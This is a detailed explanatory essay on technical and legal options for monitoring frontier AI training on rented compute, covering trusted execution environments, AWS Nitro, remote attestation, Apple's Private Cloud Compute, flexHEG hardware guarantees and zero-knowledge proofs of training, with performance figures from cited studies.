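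Endicott (2026) argues in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire* that Microsoft's push for rules "looks more like pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Requiring customer checks could put smaller compute providers at a similar disadvantage. Suppose a compliance team costs $3 million a year. That would be a negligible share of Microsoft's revenue, but 3% for a provider with annual revenue of $100 million. A customer might also prefer a large provider simply because regulators already know it.

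It is less clear that the plan would hurt small developers. Constantin reports that Microsoft would limit government testing to the "true frontier" and exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to spare smaller firms rules they can't meet. Smith presents customer checks as an extra layer of protection for these models. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in open-weight models because they create demand for cloud computing beyond a few large laboratories, as The News International notes.

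Customer checks would also give Microsoft information about firms whose models compete with its own. A start-up renting its first large cluster would have to reveal its owners, and perhaps its plans, to a company that might later want to copy or buy it. Provisions that restricted this information to compliance staff and banned its commercial use would answer much of this objection if customers could verify that Microsoft followed them.

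According to Constantin, Smith also told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong "in a national lab". If the government owned the machines, no private provider would have to promise to monitor them, but AI developers would have to trust the government with their secrets.

### Europe and China

European law sets a compute threshold but doesn't require compute providers to enforce it. Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the $10^{25}$ FLOP condition, or of learning that it will. The Act uses "provider" to mean the model's developer, so readers may wrongly think cloud companies have this duty. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on other evidence, such as its abilities and number of users. This answers some objections to a fixed threshold,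 but the evidence comes mainly from the developer and from tests of the model.

The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits governments from placing companies that host other people's data under a general obligation to monitor what they store or to search for illegal activity. But a host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety must tell the authorities, so a cloud company that came across a customer building a weapon would probably have to report it.

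China's Cybersecurity Law requires many network services to verify their users' real identities, whatever the size of the job. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover companies that offer such services to the public and set no compute threshold for the firms that rent out the chips. Neither the law nor the measures require providers to find and report large training runs.

A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 sets conditions for selling certain AI chips to China and Macau. The company that receives the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep prohibited parties from accessing them remotely. But the US government would have trouble inspecting the company's machines, and the company's own government may want it to serve some of those parties.

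## Removing the provider's ability to read: trusted execution environments

A provider whose contract rules out inspection can still read the contents of an ordinary virtual machine. Chip makers now sell hardware meant to prevent this by creating a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer where the hardware hides code and data from whoever runs the machine and detects attempts to alter them. If this works, a laboratory that rents from a rival need not consider whether the rival would benefit from reading its weights.

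### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Cloud customers have long been able to encrypt data at rest, on a disk, and in transit, on a network. Suppose a laboratory stores 600 gigabytes of encrypted weights in a provider's data centre and keeps the key to itself. A technician who copies the disk can't read the weights. But chips can't train on encrypted weights, so the laboratory's software has to decrypt them into the server's memory before the run starts. They stay readable there throughout the run, which may last months.

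Engineers call this data in use. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes it as the gap closed by confidential computing, the industry's name for running programs inside TEEs.

Homomorphic encryption also keeps the provider from reading the data, using mathematics alone, by letting a computer calculate with numbers that stay encrypted. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying the encrypted forms of 3 and 4 gives an encrypted form of 7, which only the holder of the key can decrypt. But training a model takes enormous numbers of both additions and multiplications, and schemes that support both are at least thousands of times slower than ordinary arithmetic.

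A TEE avoids most of that overhead because the processor decrypts the data inside the chip, calculates at normal speed and encrypts the results before they leave. But the customer has to trust the chip.

### How the protection works

Suppose a laboratory rents a confidential virtual machine with one GPU, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. The server's main processor needs a feature that Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. When the virtual machine starts, the main processor creates an encryption key for it and keeps the key inside itself. The processor then encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back.

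The hypervisor still decides how much memory and processor time the virtual machine gets, but it never has the key, so it can't read what the memory holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the hardware also detects tampering, including attempts to replace data with an older copy.

The GPU is harder to include because it is a separate device, and the data reaches it over connections that the provider controls. The driver, which is the program that operates the GPU, runs inside the virtual machine. It agrees on a secret key with the GPU's built-in software through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In the simplest version, both sides know a number $g$ and a large prime $p$. The driver picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, while the GPU picks a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each side then raises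 what it received to the power of its own secret:

$$(g^b)^a \equiv (g^a)^b \pmod p$$

Both now have the same number, which they use to make the key. The hypervisor can record both messages, but with large enough numbers nobody knows a practical way to work out the key from them. The hypervisor could instead try to pose as the GPU, so the GPU proves its identity with a signing key that Nvidia fuses into each chip during manufacture.

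Once the virtual machine and the GPU share a key, they exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory. The virtual machine encrypts a batch of data and puts it in the buffer, and the GPU collects it and decrypts it in its own protected memory. Anyone who controls the server can read the buffer but will see only encrypted data. A counter changes the encryption with every message, so two identical batches look different and an old message fails if someone resends it. Each message also carries a tag that exposes any alteration.

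Technicians can normally control the whole server through the management processor on its board, which could have let them bypass these protections. In confidential mode, the GPU closes every route from that processor to the customer's data. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the routes still open give only an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". When the customer shuts down the virtual machine or resets the GPU, the hardware destroys the keys.

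These protections do not restrict software that the customer lets in. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) points out that confidential hardware alone does not exclude authorised applications or the customer's own administrators. If a laboratory uses a provider's managed training service, the provider's software may run inside the protected area alongside the laboratory's data. A TEE therefore protects customers best when they bring their own software, as large laboratories tend to do.

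### One GPU, one server or one rack

Nvidia introduced this protection with its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, and has extended it with each generation since.

| Protected unit | Chips | Are the links between GPUs encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU | Hopper, Blackwell | There are none |
| A server with eight GPUs | Hopper | No |
| A server with up to eight GPUs | Blackwell | Yes |
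| A rack with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors | Vera Rubin | Yes |

Encrypting the links between GPUs matters for training because the GPUs constantly exchange partial results, which reveal something about the model and its data. In an eight-GPU Hopper server, anyone who can tap the connections inside the machine can read that traffic.

Customers can already rent the smaller units. For instance, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measures a confidential virtual machine in the cloud with a single H100, a type that Google Cloud supports. The rack is much newer. Microsoft announced a preview of it on Azure on 17 November 2026, but designed its demonstration around one server with four GPUs. The demonstration shows a finished model with 397 billion weights answering a request and involves no training. Two days later, Salvator (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA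 and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* that the companies were still working to extend confidential computing to bare-metal servers and whole racks.

Large laboratories are interested in bare metal because it lets them control the whole machine. Nvidia launched a confidential version on 21 October for developers of frontier models who use other companies' data centres, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). In Microsoft's design, the customer supplies the operating system and must secure it, while the provider and the server's management processor stay outside the protected area. This design addresses the routes that ordinary bare metal leaves open to the provider, such as the server's firmware and physical connections.

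Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Microsoft Azure, Nscale and SpaceX's AI unit among the cloud companies adopting Nvidia's system. Microsoft and SpaceX develop models that compete with their customers' models, so they have the most to gain from being unable to read customers' work. Nvidia's system doesn't cover the chips that Amazon and Google design themselves, or the AMD chips that TensorWave is to supply to OpenAI.

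### What it costs to train this way

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured training on one server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. They ran each job twice, once with the protection on and once with it off.

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
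| 41 billion weights, mostly 8-bit numbers | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, of which each token uses only some | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

The arithmetic ran as fast as before. The extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, which slowed the links by 11–18% in tests on four chips and made small messages take about four times as long. If the 117-day run in the earlier example took 13% longer, it would last about 15 more days, or the laboratory could rent 13% more chips. Some laboratories might accept the delay or the expense to keep their weights from a competitor, while others might decide that two weeks matter more.

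The performance loss can be much smaller when running a finished model. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1–3% with well-configured software, but 30–40% with standard software that was poorly suited to encryption. Part of the difference arises because the encrypted channel to the GPU adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. In one test, a model needed about 185 separate instructions for each step of its answer, which added more than two milliseconds to a step that would otherwise have taken 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay.

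In Nvidia's own inference tests, reported in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, confidential computing reduced throughput by between 1% and 7.5%, though the headline figure is "up to 98%" of normal performance. The slowdown is far larger for jobs that keep moving data on and off the chip. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of one H100 and got 45–70% more work done with the protection off.

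The training tests used at most eight chips, while a frontier run needs thousands of servers that constantly exchange data. Normally, a GPU can send data directly to the network card through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. Nvidia's guide to confidential computing (2025) lists this feature as unsupported, so the data has to go through the main processor and the bounce buffer at both ends. Asad and Grunseid found that the encrypted path between processor and GPU was about 15 to 19 times slower than the unprotected one. They didn't measure training across several servers, but this detour could slow training by far more than 13%.

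A newer standard called TDISP should remove the detour by letting the processor bring devices such as GPUs and network cards into the protected area. Microsoft demonstrated TDISP at up to 400 gigabits a second with Azure Boost, its networking and storage hardware, according to its *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* (2026). Larger protected units also help because they keep more of the traffic on the fast links inside one rack. But a run on 25,000 chips would fill almost 350 of the 72-GPU racks, and the connections between racks would also need protection.

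Nvidia promotes confidential computing to companies that build frontier models, but the customer examples on its product page involve running or storing finished models. Apple, for instance, is to use it for the servers that answer requests from its devices. Neither that page nor Microsoft's announcement describes a frontier-size training run with confidential computing, though a laboratory could have done one without disclosing it. On the published evidence, a provider can offer to make itself unable to read a small training job, but this is untested for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

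### AWS Nitro

Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, makes a similar promise by another method, the Nitro System, which underlies all the modern servers it rents out (AWS, 2024). According to AWS, no person or system has a way to log in to these servers or read a customer's memory. Staff doing maintenance can use only a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data, and AWS logs and audits each use. AWS says that "no AWS operator can bypass these controls".

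AWS also says that its employees can't access data that customers send to a GPU or to its own Trainium and Inferentia AI chips (quoted in AWSInsider, 2024).

A TEE protects customers' memory from the provider's hypervisor. Even a hypervisor built to read that memory would find only encrypted data. In Nitro, the hypervisor is part of the protection. AWS wrote it without any function for reading customers' memory, and customers rely on AWS to have done this properly and to keep it that way. Nitro's basic design would not stop AWS from installing a new version that could read memory.

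Nitro encrypts memory on newer processors, but AWS gives a virtual machine its own key only if the customer turns on SEV-SNP, the feature that TEEs on AMD processors use. General memory encryption protects against someone who steals or taps the memory chips, but it does little against the software that controls the server, because the processor decrypts the data for any program with permission to read it.

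The companies also define confidential computing differently. Nertney and Mandakolathur quote an industry consortium's definition, which requires a hardware-based TEE that can prove what it is running. AWS defines it by the result, mainly that the cloud operator and its software can't access the customer's data, and counts Nitro as an example.

The argument for Nitro is that a provider's staff can't misuse a function for reading customer data if the system doesn't have one. An engineer, or a manager at Amazon who wants to know how Anthropic trains its models, would have to get the hypervisor rewritten and installed past AWS's own controls, which is much harder than opening a file. AWS also plans to let outsiders inspect the source code and mathematical proofs for the part of the hypervisor that keeps customers separate, according to Saidi, a vice president at the company.

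Nitro still gives weaker assurance than a TEE to a laboratory that competes with its provider, because AWS controls both the servers and the design that is supposed to keep Amazon out. With a TEE, the customer depends on the makers of the processor and the GPU, which don't normally run the data centre.

### What Google can't scan

A provider that can't read customers' memory also loses the ability to find things there that customers want found. Google Cloud's Virtual Machine Threat Detection, for example, looks for malware inside customers' virtual machines, mainly software that intruders use to mine cryptocurrency. When Google launched the service in 2022, it reported in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* that 86% of the hacked cloud machines in a recent study were being used to mine cryptocurrency.

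The service runs in Google's hypervisor. According to Google Cloud, the hypervisor scans a machine's memory as soon as the customer creates the machine and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing the machine or installing anything in it. The scanner compares the names of running programs, the processor time each one uses, and fragments of the code with known characteristics of mining software. An intruder who has taken over the machine has trouble interfering with the scanner because it runs outside the machine.

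The service also checks whether anyone has tampered with the core of the operating system, and scans copies of the machine's disks for malware at least once a day. Google turns it on by default for customers who pay for its premium security product, but they can turn it off.

According to Google's documentation, the service doesn't work on Google's Confidential VMs because their memory is encrypted. It also can't scan disks that customers encrypt with keys they manage themselves.

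Google's financial guarantee has the same limit. Google offers to cover certain costs if it fails to detect mining on a customer's machines. The guarantee works like one of Williamson's hostages, since Google loses money if its monitoring fails. But Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* excludes confidential machines, whose memory Google can't read.

A promise to monitor AI training would face a similar limit, though memory scanning would be less useful for this than for detecting mining. Mining programs are mostly standard products with recognisable code. A scanner could also recognise common training software, but thousands of harmless customers use it. To learn what a model was for, the provider would have to study the customer's own code and data.

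The bigger loss is that the provider can no longer settle doubtful cases by inspecting them. If the 402 alarms in the earlier example came from confidential machines, the provider couldn't look inside any of the jobs. That would protect the privacy of the roughly 303 innocent customers, but it would also hide the undeclared training runs of the other 99.

A customer hiding a training run has reason to choose a confidential machine, but so does a hospital or a bank. A provider that treated this choice as suspicious would penalise customers for protecting themselves. If it made confidential machines standard for everyone, it could infer nothing from a customer's use of one.

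### Which signals survive

Encryption hides the contents of the customer's data, but not who the customer is, how many chips it rents or how much electricity those chips use.

| Signal | In confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Customer's identity, chips rented, hours used | Unchanged |
| Power use of a rack or a row of racks | Provider can still measure it |
| Volume and timing of network traffic | Provider can still measure them |
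| Amount of data in storage | Provider can still measure it |
| GPU readings through the management processor | Health information only |
| GPU readings through Nvidia's management software | Available to the customer, not the provider |
| Detailed counts of the GPU's internal operations | Switched off |
| Code, data and weights in memory | Unreadable |

The provider can still use the invoice to calculate an upper limit on a run's size, but its best estimate of the actual size should be lower than for an unprotected run. In Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit test, each chip did 550 trillion operations a second with protection and 627 trillion without it, so the same number of chip-hours represented about 12% less training.

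The power meters that Patel and colleagues used at Azure sit outside the servers, so confidential mode doesn't affect them, but the patterns they record may change a little. Protected chips drew less power during training because they spent more time waiting for data. In one badly configured inference test, consumption fell by a fifth, from 687 to 543 watts. Anyone who built a classifier on readings from unprotected machines would need to retest it on protected ones.

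The provider's greater loss is the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. They come from software that works through the GPU's driver, and in confidential mode the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine. Nvidia tells providers not to install a driver on their side, because the customer then couldn't use the GPU. The provider can still query the management processor, but the health information it returns probably includes temperature and little about how hard the chip is working.

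Nvidia disables the detailed internal counts that the research tool Wave depends on, except in a special mode for developers. It does so because somebody could use them to infer what a chip is doing, which is what a monitor wants to do.

Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the provider can also still cut a customer's power or network connection in confidential mode. Of the roles that Heim and colleagues describe, the provider can still keep records and enforce rules, and it can secure the customer's work better than before. But it is less able to verify what the customer is doing, because it has to rely on invoices, power use and network traffic.

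The customer can still take most of the readings that the provider has lost. Asad and Grunseid recorded power draw and how busy the chips were while the protection was on. The customer could therefore run a small classifier inside its protected area that sent the provider only "training" or "not training". But the customer controls everything in that area, including the classifier, so the provider would need proof that nobody had altered it.

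## Proving what the monitor does: remote attestation

Customers and governments, as well as providers, need proof of what a monitor is doing. If the provider runs the monitor, its customers may worry that the monitor collects more than the provider admits. A government that hears of no dangerous runs also wants to know whether the monitor was switched on. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to oversee AI systems in use, distinguishes between monitoring, which finds out what happened, and verification, which establishes that the monitoring report is true.

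The main tool for verification is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what software it is running so that someone elsewhere can check.

### How attestation works

Attestation uses hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash, which serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. To make a digital signature, the owner of a private key uses it to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

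Suppose a provider wants to check that a customer's machine is running an agreed classifier. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware and continuing through the operating system and the GPU's driver to the classifier. The processor combines these hashes in a protected register. If the register holds $m_{i-1}$ and the next component is $c_i$, the new value is

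$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means writing two numbers one after the other. Software can add to this register but can't reset it to a value of its choice, so a program that loads later can't erase the record of an earlier one.

The provider then sends the machine a new random number. The chip puts this number and the register's value in a report, and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. Without the random number, the customer could send a report from last week, when the machine was still running the agreed software.

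The provider checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It also checks the random number and compares the register's value with a published reference value for the approved software. If anything in the measured software has changed, the values will differ. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the reliability of this evidence depends on the hardware protection, the freshness of the reference values and the manufacturer's attestation service.

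The machine's main processor and its GPU need separate reports. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that combines the two. In this system, the main processor signs the measurements from start-up, while Nvidia's attestation lets a verifier confirm that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode. A monitor needs both, because even an unaltered classifier gives wrong answers if it receives false readings.

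A start-up report also doesn't show that a later "not training" message came from the classifier. To address this, the program in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) requests a new report that includes a hash of its result, so the signature covers both the program and the result.

In the terms used by the internet's main standards body, the machine is the attester, the verifier checks its evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains. The provider in this example is both verifier and relying party. A government could instead rely on a verifier it trusts, without contacting the customer's machine.

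### Genuine code can still be bad code

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) stresses that attestation can certify exactly which program is running but not whether the program obeys a policy. A monitor that secretly copied a laboratory's weights would still pass every check if its hash were on the approved list.

Somebody therefore has to read the monitor's source code before anyone approves its hash. But the machine runs a compiled version of the code, and a provider could publish harmless source while running something else. A reproducible build lets others detect this, because anyone who compiles the published source in the prescribed way gets exactly the same file and can check that its hash matches the one the machine reports.

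The provider might still run an honest monitor for most customers and a special version for one rival. A public, append-only log of the monitoring software makes this harder. If customers send data only to machines whose software is in the log, the provider has to list the special version where everybody can see it.

These methods suit a small monitor that the provider is willing to publish. They are much less useful for an AI lab's training code, which is secret and may change every day. The provider could receive a genuine hash of that code and learn nothing about what it does.

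### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation and public logs since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models on Apple's servers to answer requests too demanding for a customer's phone or computer. The operator of such a service could ordinarily read the requests, so Apple faces the same problem as a compute provider that wants customers to believe it isn't looking at their data.

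Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises "stateless computation", which means that the server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards. Even Apple's staff may not see the data during processing. Apple also promises to enforce its guarantees by technical means, to prevent attackers from singling out a particular user, and to give staff no special access to running servers, even to repair a breakdown. Outsiders must be able to verify all of this.

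Before the user's device releases the key that decrypts a request, it verifies the server's attestation and confirms that the server's software appears in a public log. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Apple's promise to publish the software images of every production build and considers this approach to transparency the most impressive part of the design.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an outside analysis, reports that Apple releases the compiled software for Private Cloud Compute and some of its source code, and that researchers can run the software in a virtual environment to watch how it handles a request. Attestation lets them confirm that Apple's servers are running the same software. But a server needs access to a request's contents to answer it, and no cryptographic protocol can force the server to delete them afterward. Deletion depends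 on the software, so users rely on researchers to notice if it fails to delete something.

Researchers have since found a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. In versions before release 5E290.3, someone with privileged network access might have been able to leak sensitive information, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public register of security faults. Apple paid the researcher who reported the flaw $150,000, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. Servers with the flaw could have passed attestation because they were running software that Apple had approved.

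In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple is now like a laboratory that rents from a rival, since Google makes the main competitor to iOS. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, wherever it runs. Apple keeps a ledger of the Google machines that run the service, to guard against supply-chain tampering. For any component that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so a forger would have to defeat all of them.

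The ledger is append-only, like the software log, so nobody can quietly remove a machine from it.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that under this arrangement users now have to trust more companies, more firmware and longer supply chains. Apple said at launch that it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

Private Cloud Compute only runs finished models, and some of its guarantees would not hold for training. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of the original design, observes that training retains data, so it probably cannot be done without leaving a trace. A training run exists to produce weights, and the laboratory saves copies of them for months. It would also be hard to stop attackers from targeting a customer whose run occupies thousands of machines for four months.

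The ban on staff access and the public log carry over more easily. But Apple can publish the software on its servers because it controls all of it. A laboratory renting a cluster would keep its training code secret, so outsiders could inspect only the monitor and the system software underneath.

### Signed measurements from the chip

Several research groups have proposed using attestation to monitor AI training, many of them with international agreements in mind. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that cloud providers could verify how customers use chips under domestic regulation, but that rival states may have no intermediary they all trust. A laboratory that rents from a competitor has the same problem on a smaller scale.

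In the simplest approach, the chip signs its own readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with a private key and a meter that counts something like clock cycles. The verifier receives the public key before the job starts and can later confirm that the readings came from that chip. The chip could report only how much computing it did, or whether the work looked like AI training. A more ambitious version could attest to facts about the model or its data, such as whether the developer had run a certain safety test.

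This description draws partly on an August 2024 workshop, and O'Gara and colleagues list many open questions, including physical security. Chip makers have mostly tried to protect a device's user from outsiders, but here the user may tamper with the device. Rahman and Tajdari likewise conclude that if a company owns the chips it trains on, the hardware has to stop the company from switching off the readings or faking them. On rented machines, the chip also has to protect against the provider, who has physical access and may want to learn more than the customer agreed to reveal.

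Accurate readings can also be incomplete. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could report on only some of its chips. A compute provider can help because it knows which chips it rented to the customer and can ask for a report from each one, but it can't do this for chips the customer rents elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed record called a workload certificate, in which the chip would sign a statement that a particular model came from particular code and data. To stop anyone from not producing a certificate, the proposal adds secure boot, which prevents a chip from running unapproved system software, while attestation only reports what is running. A limited version of these certificates exists as open-source software, but a comprehensive one does not.

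Certifying the data is difficult because training programs read examples in random order from disks outside the protected area, and an ordinary hash changes with the order. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system that uses Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 to attest to facts about models, uses a hash that stays the same in any order. A developer might use the attested hash to show that a biology model had trained on a dataset an inspector had already checked for dangerous virus genomes. This would require showing the data to the inspector but not to the compute provider.

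Another approach limits what the customer can run. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a working proof of concept, produces signed records of training that include hashes of the dataset and the finished model. Users can upload data and settings but not their own code, because arbitrary code could falsify the record. The platform supports only a few approved kinds of training for simple models. A frontier laboratory would be unlikely to accept a ban on its own training code, since that code gives it much of its advantage.

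### Watching from a separate device

Baker and colleagues doubt that today's AI chips are secure enough for their reports about themselves to be trusted, so they also describe devices that would sit beside the chips. A network tap could record a random sample of the data passing between machines, and an analyst could check whether it matched the work the developer had declared. But a tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or somebody shares the key, so it would conflict with the encrypted links that protect a laboratory from its provider.

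Somebody also has to analyse the recordings without stealing the model. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides help secure. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers so that it can trust the results, while the side under inspection controls everything that leaves the room housing them, so it can limit the results to an agreed amount of information. Neither side has to trust the other, but nobody has yet built such a cluster for this purpose.

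Petrie and Aarne propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which pairs an AI chip with a second, simpler processor that monitors its work. A sealed enclosure around both would reveal tampering and, in stricter versions, disable the chip. The second processor would have an open design that anyone could audit, and it would accept new rules only with the approval of parties named in advance.

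A flexHEG could count FLOP across a whole cluster. A full record of every operation would be too large to manage. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, or about 2.5 petabytes for the earlier example of 25,000 chips over 117 days. Instead, each guarantee processor would keep a running tally of how much every chip in the cluster had contributed to the data it holds. At eight bytes per chip, the tally would take up only 200 kilobytes. Keeping a separate figure for each chip also prevents double counting when two chips exchange results repeatedly.

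The cluster could then release a single claim, for example that training a model took less than a stated number of FLOP, without giving the exact total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents this as a way to check compliance without revealing technical details. Withholding the total would make it harder for a rival provider to deduce the model's size.

FlexHEGs are still only a design, apart from a prototype that measures power. Petrie and Aarne wanted them in large data centres by 2027, but their figures suggest that new chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from frontier training, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding a device to existing chips would be faster. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through a guarantee processor.

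### Testing a model that nobody may see

Schnabl and colleagues have built a prototype for a different task, testing a finished model when its developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the test. A TEE starts from a public software image and attests to it. After checking the attestation, the developer sends the TEE the encrypted weights and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and releases one overall result and a signed report that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. The report goes into a public log, so a user can later check that the model answering a question is the one that passed.

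The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times with a GPU that supports confidential computing. Both sides had to trust Amazon as the maker of the protected hardware, which would be uncomfortable for a laboratory that competes with Amazon.

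A government could use such an audit to learn what a model can do, which it couldn't learn from a FLOP count. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has also run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But the audit happens after training and needs the developer's cooperation, so it wouldn't reveal a run the developer had hidden.

| Proposal | Who has to trust whom | What leaves the machine | Has anyone built it? |
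|---|---|---|---|
| Signed readings (O'Gara and colleagues) | The verifier trusts the chip maker and the chip's resistance to tampering | Signed totals or a label such as "training" | No |
| Workload certificates (Baker and colleagues) | Both sides trust the chip maker | Signed links between a model, its code and its data | A limited version |
| Trusted cluster (Baker and colleagues) | Each side relies on its own safeguards | An agreed amount of test results | No |
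| FlexHEG (Petrie and Aarne) | All sides trust an open design and its enclosure | Claims such as "less than $10^{26}$ FLOP" | Only a power-measurement prototype |
| Controlled training (*AIBoMGen*) | Everyone trusts the platform | Signed hashes and performance figures | A proof of concept |
| Attested audit (Schnabl and colleagues) | Everyone trusts the hardware vendor | Hashes and one test result | A working prototype |

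### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a chip maker. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and starting weights without disclosing them. The developer then proves that each update to the weights followed the declared procedure.

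Most of the work in a neural network consists of adding up products, so these proofs need an efficient way to check a long sum. One method is called sumcheck. Suppose a developer claims that the four values of $f(x,y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, add up to 11. The checker asks for the sum over $y$ as a formula in $x$, and the developer sends

$$p(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1) = 2 + 7x$$

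The checker confirms that $p(0) + p(1) = 11$ and picks a random value, say $x = 5$, for which $p(5) = 37$. The developer then sends $q(y) = f(5,y) = 11 + 15y$. The checker confirms that $q(0) + q(1) = 37$ and picks $y = 4$. It now needs only one value of the original function, $f(5,4) = 71$, which matches $q(4)$.

A developer who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula for $p$. Two different straight lines meet at at most one point, so checking the formula at a point chosen randomly from an enormous range of numbers would almost certainly expose the lie. The commitment lets the checker confirm the last value without seeing the rest of the data. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

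Checking therefore takes little compute, but the developer has to process every intermediate value in the computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time. The published times in the table are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware and security settings.

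| System | What it proves | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | One training update | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training update | VGG-11, a small image model | About 15 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion weights | 2–4 minutes |
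| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A finished model's test score | 1.1–13 billion weights | 41–131 seconds |

*zkDL* (2023) was an early proof system designed for deep learning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows that generating a proof takes much longer than checking it. At the system's faster speed, proving 10,000 steps would take almost two days, but a laptop could check the final proof for a full run in under a fifth of a second.

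Both fine-tuning systems save work by changing only a small add-on to the model, but Xia and colleagues still put the computation for VeriLoRA's proofs at about a thousand times that of the training step itself. If the same ratio applied to the 117-day run, the proof would take the same chips about 320 years. Proving full training would probably be harder still, since every weight changes. Confidential computing added 11–24% to training time in Asad and Grunseid's tests. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) treats TEEs as the efficient alternative to proofs that take too much computation to be practical.

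*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving the finished model's test score instead of proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the committed model's score, and the computation this takes doesn't depend on how long training took. The times in the table cover the main components of the calculation.

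The weights stay secret, but the auditor has to know the model's architecture, which some laboratories would rather not disclose. The proof also doesn't establish how much computing the training used, so it couldn't show whether a run had crossed a legal threshold.

An auditor can check training with less computation by repeating it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how to do this after removing the small random differences between chips, and estimates that it is 220 times more efficient than Kaizen's proof for the same image model. But the auditor needs the customer's data and code, so the customer has to trust the auditor with them.

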